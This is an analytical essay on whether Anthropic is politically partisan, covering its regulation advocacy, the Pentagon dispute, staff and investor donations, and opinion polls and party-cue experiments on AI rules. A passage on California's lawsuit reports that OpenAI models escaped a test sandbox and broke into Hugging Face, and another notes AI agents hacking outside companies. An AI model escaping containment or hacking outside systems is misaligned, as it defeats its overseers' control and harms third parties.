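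Anthropic openly pushes for regulation. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, the California safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, and commended Wiener and Governor Newsom for their leadership. It has since given $40 million to Public First Action, money that Anthropic (2026) says cannot be used to influence elections. Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation goes further than the record supports. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026) credits a report by academic experts, whom Newsom had convened, with helping to produce SB 53. Amodei told KQED that he had "mixed feelings" about Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Anthropic had also opposed.

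Whether Anthropic exaggerates the dangers is harder to settle. Clark and Amodei published their account of the burning boat in 2016, when they worked at OpenAI and Anthropic didn't exist, so they didn't invent the worry to protect its market share. By September 2026 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also called for slowing AI development, after AI agents hacked outside companies. Their agreement is not conclusive, because large companies could still share an interest in keeping small ones out.

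Critics can cite Amodei's own statements. The Washington Examiner opinion column *Anthropic Armageddon* quotes his June 2026 suggestion that the most powerful AI systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". Fortune (2026) points out that he once predicted AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs, then toned down the warning as Anthropic prepared to sell shares. That change looks like sensitivity to investors and fits the capture theory less well, since a company that used fear to obtain regulation would want to keep the public afraid.

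The claim about smaller competitors fails for SB 53, at least as far as start-ups are concerned. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption. In August 2026 Amodei wrote that the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading developers and favour smaller ones, as quoted by Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*

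Sacks's argument is stronger against testing before release, the subject of his "DMV for AI" remark. He predicted that models would queue for approval, and that this would be a handicap against China, which he said would not adopt the same constraints. He also objected to leaving such powerful technology in a few hands. An exemption for small companies doesn't fully answer that objection, because a developer that had just outgrown it would face the same tests as Anthropic with fewer staff to handle them. The same problem could arise for powerful open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for these models while addressing their specific risks, but whether the rules do so will depend on how they are drafted.

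In defence, Kahn replies that large restaurant chains also cope with regulation more easily than small ones, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a restaurant costs far less to open than a leading AI model costs to train. Few companies would probably compete in AI even without regulation, so losing one would matter more. Kahn adds that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than those in the United States.

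Nobody has produced a document showing that Anthropic wants regulation in order to hold back rivals. The investor Gavin Baker said in August 2026 that people he trusted had heard Amodei suggest that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks noted that Amodei hadn't directly addressed it. Baker's claim is weak evidence because it is hearsay from unnamed people.

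Amodei's main reply about motive is that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. This answers only part of the charge, because a rule that made training more expensive could hurt start-ups that compete with Anthropic by training their own models, and leave those that buy access to Claude more dependent on it. While SB 53 was still a bill, Amodei told KQED that Anthropic didn't want to "stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition". So he had anticipated the accusation, and the exemption he backed would have been a sensible defence against it whatever his reasons.

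### The president's label and the leaked message

Trump made the quarrel over regulation partisan on 27 February 2026, when he wrote that the country would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how its military fights. The day before, Amodei had publicly defended the two limits he wanted in Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon. Hegseth repeated his demand that the contract allow all lawful uses and mocked the company's "defective altruism", a pun on effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with charitable giving.

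That Friday, Amodei sent his staff a 1,600-word message, which soon leaked. He argued, as quoted in Futurism's *Agnus Amodei*, that the "real reasons" the administration disliked Anthropic were that "we haven't donated to Trump" and "we haven't given dictator-style praise to Trump (while Sam [Altman] has)". The Information, which obtained the message, noted that Anthropic had shown signs before the leak of seeking a compromise with the Pentagon. The following Thursday, Amodei apologised for the tone and said the message did not reflect his "careful or considered views", according to Fortune (2026). Altman said the same day that it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

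Amodei wrote the message for colleagues, so it is better evidence of what he believed that day than a press release would be. It is weak evidence of why officials acted, because he had no more access to their deliberations than other outsiders did. In public, officials gave a different reason, the contract term, and added political insults. OpenAI, whose leaders had given money to Trump's causes, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which fits both explanations. A company that had donated heavily to Trump and then refused the same contract term would help separate the two, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did both.

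The most direct testimony about motive came later, from unnamed people. Curi and Caputo reported in September 2026 that the White House and its allies thought Anthropic had too many "Biden-era liberals" on its staff. Months earlier, officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and the president because, as one put it, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. Anonymous officials can exaggerate or settle scores, but these remarks are somewhat more credible because they go against their colleagues' interest in presenting the dispute as purely about military needs.

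The same report described a memo then circulating in the White House, written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and ranks "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The shrimp refer to some members' concern for animal suffering. The adviser named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network. Daniela's husband once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety. The adviser called these ties "The Anthropic knot".

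The family and professional connections are real, but the memo overstates them. It lists causes likely to offend conservatives, such as veganism and rights for digital minds, without directly connecting them to Amodei. He denies being a member of the effective altruism movement, and Daniela Amodei has said she doesn't identify with the term. Some Democrats dislike the movement too. One Democratic donor with money in an AI company called the movement's beliefs "crazy" and "dangerous".

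The memo targeted Amodei, although Altman, Hassabis and Musk had asked for a slowdown that same month. People close to the White House told Curi and Caputo that Amodei made an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. The choice suggests that his politics mattered, since a memo that objected only to the policy would have targeted more of its supporters. However, people around Trump already regarded Amodei as the chief spokesperson for AI safety, so even an opponent who did not care about his party might have targeted him first.

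### Where the $200 million came from

Anthropic's critics have also used campaign donations as evidence. One claim is that donors linked to the company gave $200 million, nearly all of it to Democrats. An earlier version of the claim appeared in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*. Most of the $200 million came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was an early investor in Anthropic, and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who is on its board. Employees gave about $1 million, or 0.5 per cent of the total.

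Hastings joined Anthropic's board in May 2025, after he had given Democrats more than $20 million. Moskovitz gave $38 million to a super PAC supporting Harris in 2024, and Fortune (2024) counted more than $55 million from him to Democrats over four years. He was already a major Democratic donor in 2016, before Anthropic existed. These gifts show that Anthropic attracted two rich Democrats, not that it directed money to the party. According to the Examiner's own headline, the administration approved the company as a federal AI supplier after the donations.

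Federal Election Commission data broadly support the figure for employees as it stood in early 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, analysed the commission's records up to the end of March in *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* and found that Anthropic employees had donated more than $880,000 and OpenAI employees more than $300,000. The figure is now out of date, as Transformer later counted $5.29 million from Anthropic employees to political groups and campaigns concerned with AI.

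Six contributions to Public First, which supports AI regulation, make up about 60% of that sum. Amodei gave $1 million, and five other employees together gave more than $2 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. Employees also gave about $657,000 directly to three Democratic candidates for Congress, including Wiener and Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wants stricter AI rules. Bores was running in a Democratic primary, so his donors were choosing between Democrats, and their views on AI could easily explain the choice.

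Employees also fund AnthroPAC, a committee that gives to both parties. Its gifts include $7,500 to the Republican senator James Risch and $3,500 each to the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Patty Murray. Overall, the direct gifts to candidates lean clearly towards Democrats, but so do those of the technology industry. Pardes and Burke found in *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right* that only 15% of political donations by employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta went to Republicans in one earlier midterm cycle. Anthropic's employees would need to be far more Democratic than other technology workers for their donations to set the company apart.

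### Musk, OpenAI, Zuckerberg and Andreessen

Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024, according to federal filings, and then led the administration's cost-cutting effort. He also promoted xAI's chatbot, Grok, as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. Because Musk founded and controls xAI, his political money is much more closely linked to the company than Moskovitz's is to Anthropic.

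Even so, Musk's party allegiance has not reliably predicted his views on safety. In August 2024, weeks after endorsing Trump, he said California should probably pass SB 1047, the Wiener bill that OpenAI opposed. His donations also did not guarantee good relations with Trump, and the two men fell out publicly in June 2025.

The political donations at OpenAI came from its leaders. Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according to Sherwood News' *Amodei told staff that Anthropic was targeted for lack of "dictator-style praise"*. Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. The Currency reported that Amodei privately called Brockman's donation "evil". The donations were made during the period when OpenAI's partisan gap in the Harris survey grew from 1 point to 12, but nobody has shown that the people surveyed had heard of them.

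OpenAI's employees have given in the opposite direction from its president. Mission Local examined federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 and found that OpenAI workers' political giving resembled that of workers at Anthropic, where Amodei and his staff supported the same committees for Bores and for federal safety rules. Judged by its president's donations, OpenAI would be called Republican, though its employees' donations might lead someone to call it Democratic. The claim about Anthropic's $200 million relies on an even looser test, which treats an investor's politics as the company's.

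That looser test would cause problems for several other companies. According to Fortune, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, led venture capital donors in 2024, and their giving leaned conservative. Their firm has invested in xAI and many other AI companies, not all of which would accept a Republican label. Both men explained their support for Trump partly by the needs of start-ups, including lighter regulation of AI. Sacks's reasoning about Anthropic would apply to this openly commercial argument too. A policy that benefits the person proposing it may still be good, but the benefit gives others a reason to check.

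Mark Zuckerberg is the hardest of these executives to place politically. In the four years before the 2024 election he made no large personal donations to candidates and gave through Meta's roughly nonpartisan political committee. After Trump won, Meta gave $1 million to the inauguration and ended its US fact-checking programme, which Republicans had long called censorship. These moves could reflect a change of conviction or an attempt to protect Meta from a hostile president. Donation records can't settle the question, because either motive could explain the same donation.

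### What Democratic officials added

Democratic officials have strengthened Anthropic's association with their party, most visibly in California. In March 2026 Newsom signed an order allowing the state to approve suppliers independently of the federal government. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the order "a clear shot" at the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

The partnership with Anthropic followed on 29 June. State agencies may buy Claude at half price, with free training for their workers, and cities and counties get the same offer. California's motor vehicle department was already using Claude to shorten waiting times, and other agencies were using it to find and fix weaknesses in state software. Newsom's announcement presents the partnership as a way to improve public services and doesn't mention Trump. The Washington Examiner named him in its headline, *Newsom bets California government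 on Trump-scrutinized Anthropic AI*. A Republican who read the Examiner and a Democrat who read the announcement would both have learned about the discount, but only the Republican would have received a clear signal about which political side Anthropic was on.

Newsom had ordinary reasons to sign the agreement. Anthropic is a Californian company, the state got a good price, and agencies don't have to buy anything. But Democratic officials have not always favoured Californian AI companies. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026.

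Bonta's case concerns an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI's spokesman replied in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

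There are several reasons to doubt that the suit was a Democratic counterpart to Trump's attack on Anthropic, with each party punishing the company close to the other. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already sued OpenAI over harm to users of ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes that case as the first of its kind by a state. Bonta had been "encouraged" by a conversation with Altman about children's safety in September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Altman had already given to Trump's inauguration by then, so that gift alone had not turned Bonta against the company. OpenAI itself called the July break-in a "warning shot".

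California also had money to lose. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), investment in AI helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, and half the year's AI venture capital in the state was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. None of this rules out a political motive for the timing or the choice of defendant. A similar incident at Anthropic would be a good test of whether Bonta treats the two companies consistently.

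### Do employees' politics decide a company's positions?

Many of the accusations against Anthropic assume that a company with Democratic employees will take Democratic positions. Conway, Hall and colleagues tested a version of this assumption on large American companies in *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.* (November 2026). They used AI models to search about 52,000 news articles and press releases for public positions on nine issues that divide the parties, such as climate change, abortion and guns. They found 9,917 positions taken by companies that had belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large listed firms, between 2008 and June 2025. On every issue, at least 86% of the positions were liberal.

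Conway and colleagues matched employees, executives and directors to voter records. Companies with more Democrats in any of these groups took more liberal positions. That comparison can't show whether the employees' politics or the company's positions came first, because a company known for liberal positions may attract Democratic applicants. So they also compared each company with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between companies. If employees' politics drive a company's positions, the company should take more liberal positions as its workforce becomes more Democratic.

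In that test, the link with employees mostly disappeared, while the link with board members remained. The researchers also looked at 65 cases in which a new arrival increased the number of Democrats among a company's top executives. In the year of the arrival, the company took 0.34 more liberal positions than expected, a rise of 47% over the yearly average. The effect had largely disappeared a year later. A similar test of 50 new Democratic board members was too imprecise to be conclusive, so the evidence on boards comes from the year-by-year comparison.

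These findings suggest that critics who want to predict a company's positions should look more to its leaders than to its ordinary staff. The study is a limited guide to Anthropic because the company was not in the index and AI was not among the nine issues. More important, most of the positions it covers had little to do with shaping the rules for a company's own business. Only 3% cited the company's interests in support of a policy, and companies that spent more on lobbying took only slightly more positions. Anthropic's statements on AI safety concern the product it sells, so commercial motives could matter much more.

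The researchers attribute the fading link to employees choosing companies whose views they already share, which fits Anthropic well. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 over safety concerns, and people who shared those concerns had a reason to join him. OpenAI employees with similar views have had less influence over their company's direction. They gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to support Wiener, whose first safety bill OpenAI's leaders had publicly opposed.

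## Opinion surveys: party gaps over companies and over safety rules

Greg Brockman's gift to a pro-Trump super PAC and Gavin Newsom's deal with Anthropic each gave voters a reason to link an AI company with a party, though many voters will have heard of neither. Surveys can show whether Republicans and Democrats have come to rate the companies differently, but they need separate questions to find out whether the two groups disagree about AI rules.

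### Company reputations in the Harris survey

For the Axios Harris Poll 100, The Harris Poll asks about 6,000 Americans each year which companies stand out for a good or bad reputation, and lists the 100 named most often. People in a second sample then rate the companies they know on qualities such as trust and character. Harris combines these ratings into a score for each company.

The second sample contained 16,500 people in March 2024 (Axios, 2024) and 16,585 in March 2025 (Axios, 2025). The Harris Poll (2026) interviewed 18,523 people between 13 February and 3 March 2026. The survey is less precise about any one company than these totals suggest. Harris says each person rates only two companies, so each company's score comes from about 325 people. If a third of them are Republicans and a third are Democrats, each party's score for that company comes from roughly 110 people.

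The Harris Poll confirms in its own summary that OpenAI's partisan gap grew from 1 point to 12 between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic's 1-point gap can't be compared with earlier years because the company joined the list only in 2026. Axios doesn't report which party rated Anthropic higher.

Sampling error matters with groups this small. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, an invented but plausible figure, the 95% margin of error on a gap between the parties is 1.96 × 20 × √(1/110 + 1/110), or about 5 points. The margin on a change in that gap between two years is about 7.5 points. OpenAI's 11-point change exceeds that margin, but Anthropic's 1-point gap is small enough that either party as a whole could rate the company a few points higher than the other does.

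OpenAI's party gap in 2026 was much larger than that of the grocery chain Trader Joe's in 2025, but less than half that of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Axios (2025) reported that Trader Joe's, the top company that year, scored 81.1 among Republicans and 82.9 among Democrats, a gap of −1.8. SpaceX's gap was 28.7.

A wider gap doesn't mean that a company's reputation has fallen. OpenAI's overall score in 2024 was 71.8, as Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024) reported. Leaving out independents and assuming equal numbers in each party, a 1-point gap implies scores of 72.3 among Republicans and 71.3 among Democrats. From there, several things could have happened:

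- Both parties mark OpenAI down by 10 points. Its score falls to 61.8, and the gap is still 1.
- Republicans go up by 5.5 points and Democrats go down by 5.5. The score stays at 71.8, and the gap is 12.
- Democrats go down by 11 points and Republicans don't move. The score falls to 66.3, and the gap is again 12.

OpenAI ranked 68th in both 2024 and 2026, so a collapse in its reputation among supporters of both parties is unlikely. Its score could still have fallen moderately, because its rank also depends on how other companies scored.

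A 12-point gap does not support the Washington Times (2026) report that Democrats now have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies. Even if all the movement came from Democrats, they would still give OpenAI a score of about 60, close to what the whole public gave Meta in 2024. The article also mistakenly called the gap a difference in percentage points. Harris's scores are average ratings, not the percentage of people who like a company.

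Harris changed its formula in 2026, which complicates the comparison with 2024. It dropped growth, innovation, values and good causes from its nine qualities and added relevance. That leaves six, the number Harris gives, although Axios gives seven. Axios says the change moved overall scores by 0.1 points on average, but that figure doesn't cover differences between the parties. The 2024 party gap over OpenAI was 1 point. Without the four dropped qualities, it would have been 1.8 points if all nine counted equally and both parties had rated OpenAI the same on those four. The new formula could explain a much larger gap only if Democrats had rated OpenAI much higher than Republicans did on the four dropped qualities, cancelling out higher Republican ratings on the other five.

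Anthropic ranked 15th in the Harris survey, but its net rating was negative in the May poll that Veleonis published. The later date may partly explain the difference, but Harris also lets people rate only companies they say they know. In March, Alvarez and colleagues found that people with postgraduate degrees were 26 points more likely to have heard of Anthropic than people with a high school education or less. Republicans were also less likely than Democrats to have heard of it, so the Republicans who rated Anthropic for Harris were an unusual group and may have included many who used Claude at work. Their ratings are a poor guide to what other Republicans will think when they first hear of the company.

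The party gaps for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X also moved towards Republicans, so the cause of OpenAI's gap is probably not specific to OpenAI. Brockman's donations, for example, can't explain Nvidia's gap. Harris points to the administration's embrace of AI and to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated power. In Harris's spring surveys, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their own careers and wages.

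Axios adds that younger voters, who lean Democratic, are more anxious about entry-level jobs, but age can explain only a little of the party gap. The share expecting harm was 33% among millennials, 37% among baby boomers and 42% among Gen Z. Even if Gen Z's share of Democrats were 20 percentage points higher than its share of Republicans, and millennials' share 20 points lower, the resulting gap would be less than 2 points (0.2 × 9), compared with the actual 8.

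### Support for AI rules

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked likely voters about safety rules in many different ways, and which party was more supportive depended on the wording. When AIPI described the federal government as already working with companies to test their models, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported testing. When asked to choose between voluntary and required review, 62% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats chose required review.

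The survey had about 350 respondents from each party, so each of those gaps has a margin of error of around 10 points after allowing for weighting. The 17-point swing between them is harder to dismiss as sampling error, because the same people answered both questions. A likely reason for the swing is that Republicans had the Trump administration in mind when they read about existing government tests, while Democrats cared more about making companies comply.

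Some of AIPI's highest figures probably overstate support. More than 80% in each party agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", but the question included no argument against one, and people tend to agree with pollsters' statements. The question about a bill requiring safety tests before release is better evidence because it also included the opponents' case. In each party, 72% supported the bill.

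Polls since September have found that Democrats worry more about AI, but that the parties still agree on a good deal. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about 8 in 10 adults, including most people in each party, considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, large majorities of both parties put safety ahead of innovation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) surveyed 1,000 likely Georgia voters by telephone. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October survey for ABC News and The Washington Post.

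| Field dates (2026) | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 June | Support government safety testing | 65% | 56% | +9 | AIPI |
| 10–11 June | Prefer required to voluntary review | 62% | 70% | −8 | AIPI |
| 10–11 June | Support a bill requiring safety tests | 72% | 72% | 0 | AIPI |
| 10–11 June | Prefer a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation | 56% | 73% | −17 | AIPI |
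| 15–16 September | Put safety before innovation | 73% | 80% | −7 | *Trump and AI* |
| September | AI is developing too fast | about half | about three-quarters | about −25 | Los Angeles Times |
| 7–15 October | Government should do more to regulate AI (Georgia) | 61% | 82% | −21 | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| October | AI is bad for society | 47% | 63% | −16 | The Pulse of NH |

The Georgia pollsters asked whether the government should do more instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. That question differs from all of AIPI's, and the poll covered only one state, so the last column does not show that the parties moved apart between June and October. The result is still informative about Republicans, three-fifths of whom wanted the government to do more even though Trump had unveiled his accord, under which companies police themselves, about a week before the interviews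 began.

Support for a rule also depends on who would enforce it. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,605 adults in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The gap reversed for the European Union, which about 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted. A Democrat might want strict rules on AI but doubt that Trump's officials would apply them fairly, and a question that mentions only "regulation" can't separate those views.

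Neither party has a clear lead on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a September New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge on handling the issue. In early October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) gave Democrats a small edge. The results may differ mainly because few people have made up their minds, though Navigator is also a progressive polling project. About 4 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC survey trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on the issue.

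Republicans' views of Trump's AI policy are similarly unformed. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, with 42% unsure. Asked what Trump put first, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety and the rest didn't know. In Zaller's model, followers can't adopt a leader's position until they have received it. These Republicans had not received a clear position from Trump, which may be why they still support safety rules.

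The wording of a question can change the apparent level of alarm as much as the party gap. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports a poll in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio for Guardrails Action, a group that supports strong AI regulation. Between 54% and 60% of Republicans in those states agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival. In the ABC News survey, only 24% of Republicans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI. Someone could consistently give both answers, since a danger that might arise eventually need not be a high risk. But the first poll could be cited to show that Republicans are frightened, and the second to show that they are relaxed.

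### The military limits that Republicans accepted and then rejected

Republican opinion appears to have changed most on whether a company may limit what the military does with its AI. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) polled 1,976 adults online on 25 February 2026 for ITIF, a technology think tank. Change Research polled registered voters online from 8 to 12 March. Trump's order against Anthropic came between the two polls.

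| Answer | Poll | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government disagrees | Morning Consult | 65% | 73% | −8 |
| AI companies should be allowed to set such limits, rather than having to give the military full access | Morning Consult | 43% | 58% | −15 |
| Penalising Anthropic is government overreach (people aware of the dispute) | Morning Consult | 39% | 57% | −18 |
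| Side with Anthropic rather than Hegseth | Change Research | 14% | 78% | −64 |

A party cue is a poor explanation for the fall in Republican support from 65% to 43%. Both figures come from the same one-day survey, and neither question named a politician, as far as Morning Consult's account shows. Democratic support also fell, by 15 points, so most of the Republican fall was part of a general reaction. The second question included national security as a reason to say no, and it was about permission instead of responsibility. Someone may think a gun maker has a duty to consider how people use its products without wanting it to overrule the army.

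However, Republican support was 29 points lower on the last question than on the second, while Democratic support was 20 points higher. Any good explanation has to account for both differences.

One difference in wording could explain the Republican results but not the Democratic ones. Morning Consult's question mentioned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Change Research's question, according to its own summary, left these out. It said that Anthropic's rules limit military uses "to prevent misuse", and that Hegseth thought companies had a duty to support national defence without conditions. The omitted details were Anthropic's best arguments to Republicans. In the February survey, only 35% of Republicans wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, and slightly more of them called mass surveillance too dangerous than called it necessary. But omitting those details should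 also have lowered Anthropic's support among Democrats, and their support was higher in the Change Research poll.

Hegseth's name in the question could have moved both groups, by attracting Republicans and repelling Democrats. The news could have had the same effect, because Trump's attack on Anthropic was public by the time of the second poll and some respondents would already have known which side their party was on. Both would count as party cues. If Hegseth's name caused most of the shift, Republicans who never see such a question may have no settled view of Anthropic, but a shift caused by the news could last.

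The surveyed populations also differ. Registered voters tend to be more partisan than adults in general, which would widen the gap, though hardly by 49 points. Asking people to choose between a company and a cabinet secretary may also encourage them to side with their party more than a question about a policy would.

Some of the division existed before Trump intervened. In the February survey, Republicans supported using emergency laws to make AI companies comply by 54% to 29%, while Democrats opposed it by 57% to 28%. Hegseth had already threatened Anthropic by then, so party cues could have influenced these answers too. But many Republicans may give more weight to what the military says it needs, whoever runs it. Pollsters could test this by asking one randomly chosen half of a sample about "the Pentagon" and the other half about "Pete Hegseth", in otherwise identical questions.

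### Party and the use of AI

If one party's supporters used AI much more than the other's, their experience of it might explain why they rate it differently. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) compared how often Democrats and Republicans used AI at work, using 34,749 responses from 17,369 American workers in a Gallup panel in 2024 and 2025. Democrats were 4.8 percentage points more likely than Republicans to use it frequently, meaning daily or a few times a week.

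Education accounts for nearly all of the 4.8-point gap in frequent use. Among the workers in the study, 57% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had a college degree, and a degree went with a 16.2-point higher chance of frequent use than no college education. The 27-point difference in degrees therefore explains 4.4 points of the gap (0.27 × 16.2). Republicans were more likely to have some college education without a degree, which lowers the explained amount by 0.4 points (0.07 × 5.3), to 4.0. The remaining 0.8 points are small enough to be chance.

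When Bloom and Makridis also controlled for occupation, industry, state and personal characteristics such as age, Democrats were 2.1 points *less* likely than Republicans to be frequent users. They assigned each independent to the party that person had most recently named and dropped those who had never named one, so the results provide little evidence about committed independents.

In a revised version with data from early 2026, Bloom and Makridis found the same pattern for use. Frequent use had risen to 30.1% among Democrats and 25% among Republicans, and accounting for education again removed most of the difference. Democrats' and Republicans' views of the threat to their own jobs had been statistically indistinguishable through 2025, but differed by 4.2 points by the first quarter of 2026. In 2024, Pew Research Center found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to predict that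 AI would reduce the number of jobs overall, by 70% to 58%. By June 2026, Democrats were more likely to predict this, by 75% to 68%.

Democrats became more worried about AI while using it at least as much as before, so unfamiliarity with the technology can't be the main reason. Heavier use can't explain Republicans' warmer view of OpenAI either, since Republicans use AI less than Democrats in the raw figures. But the Gallup question covered AI in general, so a Republican who had switched from Claude to ChatGPT would have given the same answer as before.

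### Why the trends don't identify a cause

Harris questions a fresh sample each year, a design known as a repeated cross-section. It shows how a party's average has changed, but not whether anyone changed their mind. The average may have changed because people switched parties or because new people joined the group being measured. The second possibility is a particular problem for company ratings, because the people who knew OpenAI well enough to rate it in 2024 may have been keener on technology than those who had heard of it by 2026.

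How much this matters depends on the size of the change. Pew recorded a fall in Republican concern from 59% in 2023 to 49% in 2026. To produce that fall through party switching alone, about 20 of every 100 Republicans would have had to leave the party, all of them from the 59 who were concerned. No departure on that scale happened, so many Republicans must have become less worried. An 11-point change in the ratings of 110 people could more easily result from changes in who those people are.

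The timing of the changes in Pew's series also makes a single cause unlikely. Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by about 15 points in both parties. Republican concern then fell from 59% to 55% in 2024, before Trump returned to office, and to 50% in 2025. Democratic concern stayed at 46% through 2024 and rose to 51% and then 56% after his return. Trump's embrace of AI as president could have caused the later Democratic rise, but it can't have caused the Republican fall in 2024, though his campaign that year might have.

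Pew Research Center found most of the movement at the ideological ends of each party. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but barely changed among moderates in both parties. This fits the theory that party messages reach the most engaged people first. It also fits a simpler explanation, that liberals already worried about the power of large companies and conservatives already disliked regulation, and both applied those views to AI as it became more important. Harris's polling on OpenAI can't distinguish between these explanations either, because its published comparison has only two dates. An election, a change of president, donations by OpenAI's leaders and rapid growth in ChatGPT use all came between them.

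Pew is better placed to make progress because it draws respondents from a standing panel. It could check how the same people answered in 2023 and 2026, and compare those who had heard of the fight over Anthropic with those who had not. But the two groups would also differ in other ways, such as how closely they follow politics. Researchers can rule those differences out only by randomly assigning who sees a party cue.

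## Experiments on party cues and executives' statements

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign each person one version of a question. Suppose they ask 2,000 Republicans whether they support safety tests for AI models, and add the sentence "President Trump opposes this" for a random half. The two halves will be much alike in age, education, interest in politics and other traits, including ones nobody thought to measure. If support is 60% in one half and 50% in the other, the extra sentence almost certainly affected support.

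Without that step, several explanations usually fit the same data. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of Germany's Green Party and of the US Democrats favoured all four kinds of AI moderation it asked about, including moderation for safety and to reduce bias, more strongly than other parties' supporters did. The study suggests that signals from party politicians help to produce this pattern. They may well do so, but people who worry about online abuse may also choose those parties for that reason.

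### Party against policy content

*Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) reports the best-known experiments on how far a party's position can outweigh the content of a policy. For the first, Cohen recruited students with strong views, either liberals who favoured welfare or conservatives who generally opposed it, and analysed the answers of 72. Each read an invented newspaper report about either a generous or a harsh state welfare plan. The generous plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus food stamps, housing subsidies and college tuition. The harsh plan paid $250, offered almost none of the extras and ended after 18 months. The report also said either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of Republicans backed the plan, or the reverse.

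Students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour). The average ratings were:

| Who backed the plan | Liberals, generous plan | Liberals, harsh plan | Conservatives, generous plan | Conservatives, harsh plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 5.22 | 5.70 | 2.38 | 3.00 |
| Republicans | 3.75 | 2.55 | 6.13 | 4.86 |

Liberals preferred a harsh plan from Democrats to a generous one from Republicans. Overall, the party information moved liberals by 2.3 points and conservatives by 2.8. The plan's content had no detectable effect of the kind expected from their ideologies.

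The students had not simply failed to notice what the plans contained. In a second experiment with 54 liberals, those told nothing about the parties' positions rated the generous plan at 4.75 and the harsh one at 3.31. Those told that Republicans backed the generous plan rated it at 3.20, and those told that Democrats backed the harsh plan rated it at 5.00.

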